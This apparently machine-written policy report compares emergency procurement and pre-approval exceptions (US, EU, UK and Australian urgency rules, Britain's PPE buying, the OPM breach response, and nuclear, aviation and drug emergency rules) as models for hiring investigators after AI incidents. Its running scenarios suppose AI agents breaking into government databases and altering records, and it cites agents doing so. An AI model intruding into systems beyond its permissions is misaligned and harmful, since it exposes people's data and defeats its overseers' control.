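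For a single purchase, however, it matters fairly little whether the intrusion counts as an attack. If it does, the $600,000 contract falls below the raised threshold, so the officer can use simplified procedures and, in some situations, approach just one firm. The competition rules in Part 6, including the written justification, would not apply. If it doesn't, she can use the urgency exception, which doesn't require an attacker, and write the justification later. She might prefer this exception because she can certify the urgency herself, whereas a finding from the head of a large department could take most of the 48 hours.

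### The European test

In the EU, national and local authorities follow Directive 2014/24/EU, which member states have written into their own laws. Article 32(2)(c) allows a buyer to negotiate directly with a supplier, without publishing a notice first, if the case meets four tests:

1. The need is so extremely urgent that the buyer can't meet the time limits for a tender.
2. Events that the buyer could not have foreseen brought about the urgency.
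3. The circumstances that made it urgent are not attributable to the buyer.
4. The buyer uses the exception only as far as is strictly necessary.

The EU's Court of Justice reads such exceptions narrowly and expects the buyer to prove that every condition holds. The unforeseeable event must also have caused the lack of time. If a ministry discovers a break-in and spends two months deciding what to do, it has caused much of the urgency itself.

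A buyer must also consider the accelerated tender. An open tender normally gives firms at least 35 days to bid, or 30 if they bid electronically, but a buyer that can show urgency can cut this to 15 days. In 1993 the Court ruled against Italy over an avalanche barrier that a public authority had ordered without a tender. More than three months had passed between the geological survey that revealed the danger and the start of work, which left enough time for an accelerated procedure.

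For the benefits agency, 15 days is far too long. After the bids close, the agency must evaluate them and, in most cases, wait out a standstill of at least ten days before it signs. If the evaluation took five days, the whole process would take 30 days. The agency therefore has a strong argument for a direct award to cover the first month. The last 12 days of a six-week contract are harder to justify, because a team hired by accelerated tender could do that work.

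Under the rules, then, the agency should sign a one-month contract on Monday and start an accelerated tender the same day. This could be a poor way to run an investigation, because the second team would spend some of its 12 days relearning what the first already knew, and changing teams makes it harder to show that nobody has tampered with the evidence. The agency could plausibly argue that six weeks with one team is strictly necessary, but it should record its reasons at the time. The Directive requires a written report on the circumstances that justified a direct award, and an award notice within 30 days of signing.

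The EU's own institutions follow a different law, the Financial Regulation, but its urgency ground is worded almost identically. The AI Office would face much the same questions if it needed investigators by Wednesday. Since 29 May 2026, Regulation 2024/2747 has also allowed joint purchases, and purchases by the Commission on behalf of member states, during a crisis in the internal market, as Arthur Cox's *Public Procurement* describes. An intrusion into one benefits database is unlikely to qualify as such a crisis, but an agent spreading through suppliers in many countries might.

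These rules may change. On 9 September 2026 the European Commission proposed a Public Procurement Act, a single regulation that would replace the three main procurement directives and apply directly in every member state, according to Jones Day's *Commission Proposes EU Public Procurement Act* (2026). Buyers would then no longer have to deal with differences between national versions. The Commission's *Commission proposes simpler and more strategic Public Procurement rules* expects administrative savings of €650 million a year. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text, so Article 32 remains the test for now.

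One political aim of the reform is to allow a preference for European products in certain strategic sectors, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS 2026). If legislators extended that preference to security services without an exception for emergencies, a ministry could have fewer forensic firms to call on.

### Britain and Australia

Britain's *Procurement Act 2023* keeps much of the European test. Under paragraphs 13 and 14 of Schedule 5, a buyer may make a direct award if what it buys is strictly necessary for reasons of "extreme and unavoidable urgency" and the urgency prevents a competition. Urgency doesn't count as unavoidable if the buyer caused it, by action or inaction, or could have foreseen it.

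A buyer that meets this test can use a supplier it would normally have to exclude, if nobody else could do the work in time. This could matter in AI forensics because the market is small, but it would be risky to give a firm with a record of serious misconduct access to a compromised database.

Britain is stricter than the other systems about telling the public beforehand. According to the government's guidance, *Direct Award*, buyers must publish a transparency notice before nearly every direct award, which was voluntary under the previous law. They must then publish a contract award notice before signing. Most direct awards also require a standstill of eight working days, but extremely urgent ones do not. The buyer can still choose to wait, according to Ward Hadaway's *Procurement in a nutshell*.

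There is no minimum gap between the transparency notice and the award, according to Osborne Clarke's *Direct awards get post-pandemic overhaul under the new UK Procurement Act*. The benefits agency could therefore publish both notices on Monday evening and sign the contract that night. Its staff would also have to confirm that they had assessed conflicts of interest, which is sensible because the best forensic firm may also work for the company whose agent broke in.

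Other intruders could learn from an early notice that the database is still vulnerable. The agency should describe the service in general terms. The Act also allows it to withhold information on national security grounds, though an ordinary benefits database might not meet that standard.

Section 42 of the Act also lets ministers make regulations allowing direct awards of specified contracts if they consider this necessary to protect life, health, public order or public safety. Freshfields' *The Procurement Act 2023* describes this as a key change from the old law. These awards are also exempt from the mandatory standstill. An incident in which an AI agent altered records in an ambulance dispatch system would fit the wording well. Unauthorised reading of benefit claims probably wouldn't, unless payments stopped on a scale that threatened public order.

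A buyer can rely on section 42 only after a minister has made regulations, so it suits a wave of incidents better than a single break-in. Bevan Brittan's *Procurement Bill Byte 2*, written before the bill became law, suggests that this power may cover some urgent situations that were foreseeable, which would be a big advantage.

Australia's Commonwealth Procurement Rules call a purchase from chosen suppliers a "limited tender". Above the value at which open tenders become the norm, paragraph 10.3 allows a limited tender in cases of extreme urgency if events "unforeseen by the relevant entity" mean that an open tender couldn't deliver in time. The agency must record why the purchase qualified and was value for money, and report the contract on the government's tender website within 42 days. In the invented case, the agency could sign on Monday and complete most of the paperwork afterwards.

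| System | How urgent? | What if the buyer could have seen it coming? | Limit on the purchase | Public notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | Serious injury to the government if it can't limit the number of firms | Not a bar in itself, but poor planning is no justification | Time needed for the urgent work and a competitive replacement, normally one year at most | Justification within 30 days after award |
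| EU | Too urgent for the tender time limits | Exception unavailable | Only what is strictly necessary | Award notice within 30 days after signing |
| UK | Too urgent for a competition | Exception unavailable, though section 42 may help | Only what is strictly necessary | Two notices before signing |
| Australia | Too urgent for an open tender | Exception available if the agency did not foresee the event | No specific limit on duration | Contract report within 42 days |

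### Can a predicted incident be unforeseeable?

The European and British exceptions apply only to unforeseeable events, so their reach depends on how broadly a court defines the event. By the autumn of 2026, it was foreseeable that an AI agent would break into a government computer, because OpenAI's agents had done it in June and American agencies had published guidance on such incidents. If a court considers only that general kind of event, the exceptions are nearly useless for AI incidents. No one could have predicted that a particular agent would enter a particular claims database on a particular Monday, but almost any event is unforeseeable when defined that narrowly.

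The Court of Justice has sometimes taken a strict view of what a buyer should foresee. In a 1996 case, a German waterways office ordered dredging work without the required notice after another authority had refused to approve its original plans. The Court held that the office should have foreseen a refusal, because any body whose approval is required may raise objections. By similar reasoning, any large agency that connects a database to the internet should foresee a break-in and the need for someone to investigate it.

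The Commission was more generous in its 2020 guidance on buying during the COVID-19 pandemic. Epidemiologists had warned of a pandemic for years, yet the Commission said that authorities could not have foreseen the events and their specific development, or planned for what hospitals would need. It considered the scale and timing of the need and did not hold the general warnings against the buyers. This is decent support for the view that an incident can be legally unforeseeable even if experts predicted it. But guidance doesn't bind the Court, and the Commission wrote it when governments across Europe desperately needed masks and ventilators.

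A single intrusion looks more like the German case than the pandemic. Large organisations get hacked regularly, and they can hire forensic help in advance for a modest fee. A court might excuse an agency caught by one of the first AI incidents, particularly if the agent behaved in a way nobody had seen before and ordinary investigators couldn't deal with it. It would probably be less lenient if the same agency were caught again. The exception therefore becomes harder to rely on as AI incidents become more common and agencies need outside help more often, so advance contracts are the safer way to get that help.

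The European and British tests depend on what the contracting authority could have foreseen, so a warning sent to the authority itself should count for more than a forecast in a specialist journal. If a British agency had received a warning like OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal, left the flaw unfixed and suffered a second break-in, it could hardly call the urgency unavoidable, because it would have foreseen the danger and contributed to it by doing nothing.

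Taken literally, the Australian wording is more lenient toward careless agencies, because an event is "unforeseen" if the agency did not foresee it. An agency that listed rogue AI agents in its risk register might then have a weaker claim to the exception than one that never thought about them. A sensible auditor would presumably consider what the agency ought to have expected, but "unforeseeable" would make that test explicit and remove an incentive not to look for risks.

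American law mostly avoids the problem of foreseeability because its test is based on injury to the government. An officer can admit that everyone expected the incident and still show that a month's delay would do serious harm. A rival firm could object that the agency had years to arrange a forensic contract and is using urgency to excuse poor planning. Each published warning will strengthen that objection. The officer's best answer is to base her justification on the harm from the ongoing intrusion and keep the contract short.

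If an agency wrongly awards a contract without a tender, the investigators it hires will probably finish before anyone can stop them. EU law lets a rival supplier ask a court to declare an unlawful direct award ineffective, and national deadlines for doing so can run to six months after signing, long after a six-week investigation would have ended. The agency might still face a fine or a claim for damages, so officials have to weigh that risk against the risk that an intruder still has the passwords.

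## What happened when governments bought under emergency rules?

Urgency exceptions have let governments buy quickly in real emergencies. But auditors sometimes couldn't work out why officials had chosen a supplier, and some urgent contracts lasted more than a year. Britain's purchasing of protective equipment in 2020 is the largest case and probably the best documented. A purchase by the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) in 2015, after hackers stole its records, was far smaller but is much closer to AI incident response.

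### Britain's race for masks and gowns

When COVID-19 reached Britain, hospitals began to run short of personal protective equipment (PPE), such as masks, gowns and gloves. By 31 July 2020 the government had awarded over 8,600 pandemic contracts worth £18.0 billion, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into government procurement during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020). New contracts made up £17.3 billion of this, of which officials awarded £10.5 billion without any competition and £6.7 billion through framework agreements, which suppliers would have competed to join. About 1 per cent of the money went through a new competition.

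The health department awarded 174 contracts in the 2019–20 financial year. Together with its national bodies, it awarded 7,477 in the first seven months of 2020. To cope, the government brought in about 450 staff from several departments to buy PPE, and the official who led the buying team later said he had no expertise in it.

Ministers and officials defended the direct awards by saying that governments around the world were outbidding one another for the same masks. In March 2020 the health department told the Treasury that only two weeks of stock remained, which was too little time for even an accelerated tender. Matt Hancock, then health secretary, said the approach was to deal with "any legal headaches later" because the main goal was to save lives. Jonathan Marron, a senior official in his department, said the department had accepted that it would pay higher prices.

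In *Module 5 Report*, the findings of the public inquiry she chairs, Hallett (2026) largely accepts this defence of buying without tenders. She describes prices that rose daily, if not hourly, and concludes that the government got equipment at the speed and scale the crisis required. She is much more critical of how officials decided which offers to look at first.

### The priority lane

More than 15,000 suppliers offered PPE, far more than officials could sort. People with contacts in government wrote to ministers, members of parliament and senior officials, who passed the offers on and kept asking about their progress. In March 2020 officials set up a separate mailbox for these offers. This became the High Priority Lane, or VIP lane, which closed in May.

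Every offer eventually had to pass the same technical and financial checks. But officials sorted offers in the lane by easier criteria and aimed to contact those suppliers within 24 hours. Each of them had its own caseworker, whose feedback could help it fix an incomplete offer. Speed was a big advantage because officials generally stopped treating an offer as credible after two weeks, so an offer in the ordinary queue could pass that limit before anyone assessed it.

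The table uses the inquiry's counts. The percentages for success and quality problems, and the value of the ordinary contracts, are calculated from them.

| | Priority lane | Ordinary route |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers who made offers | 430 | 15,194 |
| Suppliers who won contracts | 54 (12.6%) | 160 (1.1%) |
| Contracts awarded | 117 | 257 |
| Total value | £4.2 billion | about £4.4 billion |
| Contracts made directly with a manufacturer | 11% | 28% |
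| Contracts with a quality problem after final checks | 21 (18%) | about 19 (7%) |

A supplier in the lane was about twelve times as likely to win a contract as one outside it. Officials who had worked on the lane told the inquiry that its offers were larger and more credible. That could explain the success rate, but better offers should also have led to better contracts, and the lane's contracts seem to have turned out worse. They were more often with middlemen, had higher average unit prices and more often had problems.

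The comparison has weaknesses. The price figures cover only 262 contracts and don't adjust for the date, exact product or speed of delivery, and the lane's offers tended to be accepted earlier, when the market was most frantic. The lane's average contract was also about twice as large, so more could go wrong with each one. Even so, the data provide little evidence that a recommendation was a good sign. Among people who recommended a successful supplier and gave evidence to the inquiry, nearly two-thirds had made no checks on the supplier.

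The lane also took staff away from other offers. At its height, it had 38 of the buying operation's 508 officials, or about 7 per cent, to deal with under 3 per cent of the suppliers. Those officials were among the more experienced. An internal update in April 2020 warned that "VIP escalation is obstructing progress of more viable opportunities" with larger manufacturers.

Hallett found no evidence of corruption in the final decisions to award contracts, but found that the lane favoured suppliers with connections to the government. Of the 36 people whose recommendations led to contracts, 15 had links to the governing Conservative Party, though the lane also took offers recommended by opposition politicians. The world shortage doesn't explain the lane, because Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland bought in the same market without one, and an expert witness could find no equivalent in any other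 country.

In January 2022, 20 months after the lane had closed, the High Court ruled that its use had breached the duty to treat suppliers equally. The case concerned contracts with two suppliers from the lane. The judge thought both would very probably have won their contracts anyway, so the ruling left the contracts in place.

### Records, notices and late approvals

Officials have had trouble counting the companies that won contracts through the lane. The National Audit Office counted 47 in 2020. In October 2025 a health minister told Parliament that the number was 52, after officials found another company while gathering evidence for the inquiry (Smyth, 2025). The inquiry counted 54. Different definitions may explain some of the variation, but officials had not always recorded who recommended a supplier, and they had put at least one company in the lane by mistake.

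Late publication made the awards harder to scrutinise. The health department missed the 30-day deadline for award notices on 504 (94 per cent) of 535 PPE contracts awarded directly. Officials blamed their workload and computer systems that required them to collect the details by hand. Northern Ireland's buying body missed the deadline for only 7 of 48 contracts, which suggests that delays as widespread as England's weren't inevitable, although the smaller body had an easier job because it had fewer notices to publish.

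The shortage of masks is a weaker excuse for some service contracts. The Cabinet Office signed an £840,000 contract for focus groups and other communications work on 5 June 2020, three months after the work had begun. It signed another, worth £3.2 million for help with buying PPE, more than four months after the start date. Until there is a detailed contract, a buyer has little to hold the supplier to if the work is poor.

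Checks for conflicts of interest also missed some ties between suppliers and the government. Ayanda Capital won a £252.5 million contract for masks. One of its advisers had sat on a government trade advisory board, and an official in the trade department vouched for him. The standard form asked only about ties to the health department and its agencies, so the company could accurately declare no conflict. According to Hallett, there was at least a possible or perceived conflict, which officials should have spotted and dealt with.

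Retrospective approval did little to control spending. In December 2020 and January 2021 the Treasury refused the health department's late requests to approve spending that included £13 billion on PPE. The refusals put irregularities on record in the department's accounts, but the department had already made the purchases.

Requiring approval in advance sometimes did slow the response. Baroness Harding, who ran the testing programme, told the inquiry that limits on what it could spend without Treasury approval had reduced testing capacity in the autumn of 2020. In July, when the programme wanted £1.1 billion for laboratories, a senior official complained that departments were taking decisions one after another instead of in parallel. The minister responsible for approving the spending objected that he had been given less than a day to consider it. The process therefore delayed the money without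 leaving enough time for a proper check.

### How much was lost, and why

The British governments spent about £14.9 billion on PPE and wasted almost £10 billion of it. Most of the waste came from ordering too much, which competitive tenders would not have prevented. Officials didn't know how much equipment hospitals had or how fast they were using it, so they assumed the worst. They ordered more than a year's supply for a reasonable worst case, according to HM Treasury's *Pursuing Recoveries and Preventing Reoccurrence* (2025), the final report of the Covid Counter Fraud Commissioner, Tom Hayhoe.

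Fraud was a much smaller problem, according to official estimates. The health department put its losses from PPE fraud at £256 million, less than 2 per cent of what the governments spent, and had recovered about £63 million by December 2024. The £10.9 billion figure often cited in discussions of pandemic fraud covers fraud and error in all the government's COVID-19 schemes, including business loans and grants. The government has recovered £1.8 billion of that.

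These estimates may rise. The UK Government's *Government Response to the Final Report of the Covid Counter Fraud Commissioner* (2026) acknowledges that the true total for all schemes is probably higher. Hayhoe reported that eight disputed PPE contracts, with £325 million in possible recoveries, were still unresolved. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 5 ‘In Brief’ summary* (2026) says the inquiry is withholding a chapter on one supplier, PPE Medpro, until criminal proceedings end.

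The extent of the equipment's quality problems became clear only later. In November 2020 the health department put the failure rate at 0.5 per cent by volume. It later classified 3.86 billion items as unfit to send out, about a tenth of everything that it and the NHS supply body had bought between March and June 2020. The two measures aren't identical, but the gap is large. Gowns did worst. About 52 per cent failed safety standards, and their warranties had expired before anyone tested them, according to UKPOL's *Government Releases Cost of Failed Covid Contracts*. An audit six months after the purchases would have missed much of this.

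### Help for the victims of a data breach

In April 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) discovered that hackers had stolen the personnel records of about 4.2 million current and former federal employees. It wanted a company to notify them, watch their credit records for signs of fraud and insure them against identity theft. OPM was buying a service in a hurry because of a computer intrusion, which is much more like buying during an AI incident than ordering masks is.

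OPM published its request on 28 May and gave companies about a day and a half to respond. On 2 June it awarded a contract worth up to about $20.8 million to the Winvale Group, which would rely on a specialist firm, CSID, to provide the service. OPM announced the breach on 4 June, and the first notices went out the following week.

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) formally held a competition, but it gave companies only a day and a half to bid, which favoured those that already had a proposal ready. In December 2015 OPM's inspector general reported that the contracting officer had broken federal purchasing rules and the agency's own. Among other failings, officials had done too little market research and had not planned the purchase properly.

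When the service began, many employees received an email from an unfamiliar commercial address that asked them to click a link and enter personal details, which their security training had told them not to do. The Defense Department briefly suspended the emails to its staff. More time to plan might have prevented this problem, since testing the message on a few employees would probably have revealed it.

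OPM had known about the intrusion for about six weeks before it asked for bids. It needed some of that time to find out whose records the hackers had taken, but it could have researched the market and drafted the terms at the same time. Instead, it saved time on bidding, the one step where outside companies could compete. Giving bidders three more days would have lengthened the wait between discovery and award by about 6 per cent.

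The government moved more slowly after a second, larger theft from OPM, of records used in background checks. On 9 July 2015 it announced that the theft affected 21.5 million people. On 1 September it announced that it had chosen a company, ID Experts, to provide protection for them, with an initial order worth about $133 million. Notices started going out around the end of September. Officials had nearly eight weeks to choose a supplier, but the victims waited that much longer for protection. The government also signed advance contracts that agencies could use for similar services after later breaches.

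### Urgent contracts that ran too long

In *Noncompetitive Contracts Based on Urgency Need Additional Oversight* (2014), GAO examined 34 urgent contracts at the Defense Department, the State Department and the US Agency for International Development. Ten had run past the usual one-year limit without the required finding of exceptional circumstances.

Eight of the ten contracts exceeded the one-year limit only when officials extended them. Some officials treated each extension as a separate action, so a ten-month contract could have a six-month extension without either part exceeding a year. The rule was unclear on this point, and a 2015 amendment required a separate finding for an extension that takes an urgent contract past one year.

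GAO started with 62 contracts that the agencies' records listed as urgent, but 28 of them had not used the urgency exception, so the agencies had no reliable count of how often they used it. GAO's sample was too small to measure how common overlong contracts are across the government, but it shows how they come about. Extending a contract with a company that already knows the job is much easier than holding a new competition, and the official extending it never has to claim a new emergency.

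Another risk of letter contracts, according to a GAO warning cited by Fiorentino, is that the government's requirements may change before the terms are settled, leaving it to pay for work it didn't need. An investigation into an AI agent would be prone to this because nobody knows on the first day how many systems the agent has reached.

### When discretion lowers prices

Auditors tend to examine cases like these because something went wrong, so the cases can't show whether giving officials more freedom usually helps. Economists have tested this more directly, but their results seem to conflict.

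*The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) reports a field experiment with 600 government purchasing officers in Punjab, Pakistan, who bought simple goods such as paper and printer toner. Normally a separate accounts office had to approve their paperwork before a supplier was paid, and it could keep asking for more documents. The experiment gave some officers more cash to spend without prior approval and limited the documents the accounts office could demand.

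Prices fell by 9 per cent for the officers with more autonomy, and quality did not suffer. The savings were larger where the accounts office tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year, probably because shopkeepers charge more when they expect to wait months for payment. Offering other officers performance bonuses had little effect on average but helped where the accounts office was prompt.

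In *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement*, Szucs (2024) studied a 2011 Hungarian reform that let officials choose which firms to invite to bid if a contract's expected value was below a threshold. Many officials set the expected value just under the threshold. Where officials had this freedom, the government paid higher prices and the work went to less productive, favoured firms.

The two studies examined different rule changes. Officers in Punjab gained freedom from an approver, while officials in Hungary gained the power to decide who could compete. The Punjab officers also had to record their purchases in detail, so researchers could compare what different officers paid for similar pens and paper, and overpayments to a friend might show up in the data. Researchers had no such comparison when a Hungarian official invited three hand-picked firms to bid for an unusual job.

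Reducing the approver's power should therefore lower prices if the main problem is that he is slow or wants a favour, but if the problem is the buyer, it removes the person most likely to catch him.

Evidence from Italy falls somewhere in between. Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo (2018), in *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance*, compared public works contracts just above and just below a value threshold. Below it, buyers could more easily restrict who was invited to bid. When buyers had this discretion, the same firms were more likely to win repeatedly, but the results were no worse and may have been better. This pattern would fit buyers rehiring builders that had done good work. Favoritism could also explain the repeat wins, but it would probably have made the results worse.

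Britain relaxed its procurement and approval rules at the same time in 2020. Officials no longer had to run competitions, and they had to approve very large contracts within hours or days. The politicians and senior officials who might normally have restrained them were also recommending suppliers and asking for updates. This put caseworkers in the priority lane under pressure from some of the people who should have protected them from it.

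### Buying help after an AI incident

An agency that needs investigators after an AI incident will probably choose among a handful of firms rather than sort 15,000 offers, so it won't need anything like the priority lane. It could still favour acquaintances, because an official in a hurry is likely to phone someone she knows or someone a colleague recommends. The people best placed to recommend an AI investigator may work for AI developers, which have an interest in who gets the job. The form that Ayanda filled in would not reveal a link to a developer, because it covered only links to the buying department and its agencies.

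Waste on the British scale is very unlikely, because most of the £10 billion went on goods that nobody used, and an agency hiring investigators isn't building a stockpile. Overpaying also matters less. If a fair price for the imaginary $600,000 contract from the previous section were $480,000, the agency would lose $120,000, which could easily be less than the harm from leaving an intruder in a benefits database for another month. Hiring an incompetent firm would be a worse mistake, because the firm might destroy evidence or declare the database clean when it wasn't.

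A bad investigation is also harder to detect than a defective gown. A laboratory can test a gown against a published standard, though Britain did so too late, but there is no similar test for a report that concludes an AI agent has left the network. The agency may learn that the report was wrong only when the agent reappears, and it may never find out whether a rival firm would have done better.

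The 9 per cent saving in Punjab came from standard goods whose prices researchers could compare, so it is a poor guide to what an AI agency would gain from buying with fewer controls. The finding about slow approvers probably applies better to an AI agency, since a forensic firm that expects to wait months for payment might also charge more or take another client first.

Britain's emergency programme to build ventilators may be a better model than its purchases of PPE, because the government was paying for specialised work that might fail. The Cabinet Office placed its own commercial specialists inside the design projects, and the Ministry of Defence's cost analysts checked the firms' bills. The government still wrote off £143.1 million on designs and parts it didn't use, but Hallett judged that the controls suited the programme's purpose, since the government had accepted the risk of failure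 in advance. An agency could similarly put one of its engineers alongside the forensic team to follow its daily work, if it had an engineer to spare during an incident.

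## How do nuclear power, aviation and medicine allow action before approval?

Acting on investigators' findings in a regulated industry can mean departing from a licence or changing an approved product. Nuclear power, aviation and medicine have had decades to work out when people may do that before a regulator agrees. They give people a lot of freedom to stop a dangerous activity or go back to a version that worked. They usually require more evidence for introducing something new, though in one well-known case they required too little. AI companies and regulators could copy much of this, but the rules rely on conditions that AI mostly lacks.

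### Departing from a nuclear licence

A nuclear plant in the United States runs under a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The licence includes technical specifications, which set detailed limits, such as how many safety pumps must be working. In July 1982, three years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, the commission voted 5–0 to propose a rule on departing from these limits in an emergency (Chilk, *Staff Requirements*, 1982).

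The rule, now 10 CFR 50.54(x), allows a nuclear plant to take reasonable action that breaks its licence conditions or technical specifications. The action must be needed immediately to protect public health and safety, and no permitted action that would protect people adequately can be "immediately apparent". Operators therefore have to prove only that they couldn't see a lawful alternative in the time they had, even if one existed.

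The NRC doesn't have to approve the departure, but under paragraph (y) someone at the plant who is at least a licensed senior operator must, as the NRC explains in *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification*. A senior operator holds a personal NRC licence to direct the people at the controls. An operating reactor has one in the control room at all hours, so approval takes about as long as a conversation.

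The plant must tell the NRC as soon as practical, within an hour at most, and send a written report within 60 days. The permission covers only what the emergency immediately requires, so the ordinary limits apply again once the danger has passed, without anyone having to declare the emergency over. *Facility licensee requirements*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), has almost the same test for reactors licensed under the NRC's newer Part 53.

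Plants in the path of hurricanes have used the rule to bring guards indoors when their security plans required guards at exposed posts. In 2009 the NRC wrote a separate provision for suspending security measures in severe weather, which is sensible when people keep using an emergency exception for the same purpose. But these cases are poor evidence of how well the rule would work in a reactor accident, because bringing guards indoors is a modest use of it.

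### When shutting down adds risk

Some problems at a nuclear plant are urgent but not immediately dangerous. Suppose a safety pump fails and the technical specifications give staff three days to repair it or shut the reactor down, but the repair will take four. According to the NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2023), a reactor is safest when it is either running at power or fully shut down, and moving between the two can add risk. Enforcing the three-day limit could therefore make the plant slightly less safe.

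The plant can ask for a notice of enforcement discretion, a waiver in which NRC staff review the request and agree not to enforce a limit for a short time. The plant must show that the extra time causes no net increase in risk after compensating measures, such as posting people to watch for fires. One way to measure the risk is to subtract the normal yearly frequency of core damage from the frequency with the pump out of service, and multiply the difference by the length of the delay.

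As an invented example, suppose the yearly frequency of core damage rises from 1 in 100,000 to 4 in 100,000. One extra day then adds about a 1 in 12 million chance of core damage, before any compensating measures. Engineers can calculate this because they have detailed models of how reactors fail. No AI developer could produce a comparable figure for letting a suspicious agent run for another day.

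The NRC prefers to amend the licence if there is time. It normally gives the public 30 days to comment on an amendment, but can shorten that period in "exigent" circumstances. In an emergency that would otherwise force a shutdown or keep a plant from restarting, it can issue the amendment and notify the public afterwards, as long as the change involves no significant hazard. It refuses these shortcuts to a plant that created the urgency by applying late, much as American purchasing rules don't accept poor planning as a reason to skip competition.

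### The pilot's authority

Pilots have the broadest exception. Under 14 CFR 91.3, the pilot in command has final authority over the aircraft. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, she may break any of the general flight rules without approval, to the extent the emergency requires. If she departs from an air traffic controller's clearance, she must tell the controller as soon as possible. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ask for a written report afterwards, and an airline pilot must send one without being asked, within ten days of returning to her home base.

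On 15 January 2009, birds disabled both engines of US Airways flight 1549 shortly after it left New York. Controllers offered Captain Chesley Sullenberger runways, but he judged that he couldn't reach them. He landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes after the bird strike, which left no time for even a very quick approval process. All 155 people on board survived.

The exception covers only what the emergency requires. A pilot with smoke in the cabin may land on a closed runway, but she can't cite the smoke to justify taking off from it an hour later. The FAA can question her judgement afterwards and suspend her licence. Perhaps the best safeguard is that she is on board and shares the risk of a bad decision. An engineer who lets a dangerous agent keep running, or shuts down one that a hospital depends on, will rarely be among the people hurt.

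### The A320 directive of November 2025

Pilots can respond to an emergency in flight, but they can't fix a software fault in thousands of aircraft. Regulators address such faults by issuing airworthiness directives, which are binding orders to inspect, repair or change a type of aircraft. They normally consult airlines and manufacturers first, but they can skip the consultation by issuing an emergency directive.

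At 17:48 UTC on 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down at 35,000 feet in clear, smooth air. It lost about 100 feet, and 22 of the 124 people on board suffered minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes American accident records. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French accident investigators, records that the autopilot corrected the aircraft after four or five seconds.

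Investigators sent the computers that control the elevators and ailerons to Thales, which made them. Airbus suspected a recent software version, L104. Airbus (2025) said on 28 November that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls, and asked airlines to take immediate precautions. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the FAA made those precautions compulsory the same day.

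| Date | Step | Days since the event |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | JetBlue flight pitches down | 0 |
| 28 November | Airbus alerts airlines, EASA and FAA issue emergency directives | 29 |
| 29 November, 23:59 UTC | EASA's directive takes effect | 30 |
| 1 December | Fewer than 100 of about 6,000 aircraft still need the fix | 32 |
| 5 January 2026 | FAA publishes its directive as a rule and invites comments | 67 |
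| 19 February | FAA's comment period ends | 112 |
| 16–30 April | EASA consults on a replacement | 168–182 |
| 8 July | EASA issues the replacement | 251 |
| 22 July | The replacement takes effect | 265 |

EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025) required airlines to fix each affected aircraft before its next flight once the directive was in force, but allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a place that could do the work. The fix was to go back to the previous software, L103+. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* reported that this took a few hours at most on newer aircraft, while older ones needed a hardware change. Three days after the alert, Airbus (2025) reported that the vast majority of the roughly 6,000 aircraft had the modification.

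The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that the directive applied to 2,007 US-registered aircraft, of which only about 550 might need work. It estimated labour at three hours, or $255, per aircraft and gave no figure for parts. Assuming a crash would do $255 million of damage, a low figure for a full airliner, the labour is worth its cost if it reduces an aircraft's chance of crashing by one in a million. Parts and cancelled flights would raise the cost, but FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reported that American and Delta largely finished the work with little disruption.

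US law lets an agency skip public comment for "good cause", such as when the usual procedure would be impracticable or against the public interest. The FAA based its finding of good cause on the worst case, in which the fault moved the elevators far enough to exceed the aircraft's structural limits, although the event over the Gulf had been much milder. The regulators also acted before the cause was proven. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) notes that the American investigation was still going on and that outsiders could only guess why the new software was vulnerable.

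Nearly all of the 29 days before the directives were spent finding out what had happened, as in the AI incidents. But once Airbus had identified a suspected cause, a consultation would have delayed the directives. EASA's later consultation lasted two weeks, and a directive normally takes effect 14 days after issue, according to EASA's *Notification of a Proposal to issue an Airworthiness Directive* (2026). Those two steps alone would have kept aircraft flying with the faulty software for four more weeks. The replacement directive took 97 days from proposal to effect, though EASA had no reason to hurry by then.

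Skipping consultation probably made the initial instructions less precise. By 29 November, Airbus had revised its alert twice and clarified which aircraft configurations the alert covered. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) tightened the definition of the faulty computer and allowed airlines to install approved computers newer than L103+. EASA consulted before allowing these newer computers, which it had not done before ordering the return to old software.

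### Medicines that arrive before approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally approves a drug only if there is substantial evidence, usually from controlled trials, that it works. An emergency use authorisation allows people to use an unapproved product, or an approved product for a new purpose, on weaker evidence. The health secretary must first declare that circumstances justify such authorisations. The FDA may then authorise a product if it finds that:

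- the disease or other threat can be serious or life-threatening
- it is reasonable to believe, on all the evidence, that the product "may be effective"
- the known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks
- there is no adequate, approved and available alternative.

The FDA can attach conditions, such as monitoring for side effects and giving patients a fact sheet. It can revoke the authorisation if the product no longer meets the criteria. Otherwise the authorisation normally lasts until the health secretary ends the declaration, though the company can apply for full approval in the meantime.

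The health secretary made the declaration for COVID-19 medicines on 27 March 2020. A day later, the FDA authorised the malaria drugs hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine for patients in hospital who couldn't take part in a trial. The supporting evidence came from laboratory results and small, weak studies. President Trump had publicly promoted hydroxychloroquine. On 24 April the FDA warned that the drugs could cause dangerous heart rhythms.

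The best evidence came from RECOVERY, a large randomised trial in British hospitals. Results released on 5 June showed that 25.7 per cent of 1,542 patients assigned hydroxychloroquine had died within 28 days, compared with 23.5 per cent of 3,132 who received usual care. The difference could have been due to chance, but the results made a useful benefit very unlikely. The FDA revoked the authorisation on 15 June, 79 days after issuing it.

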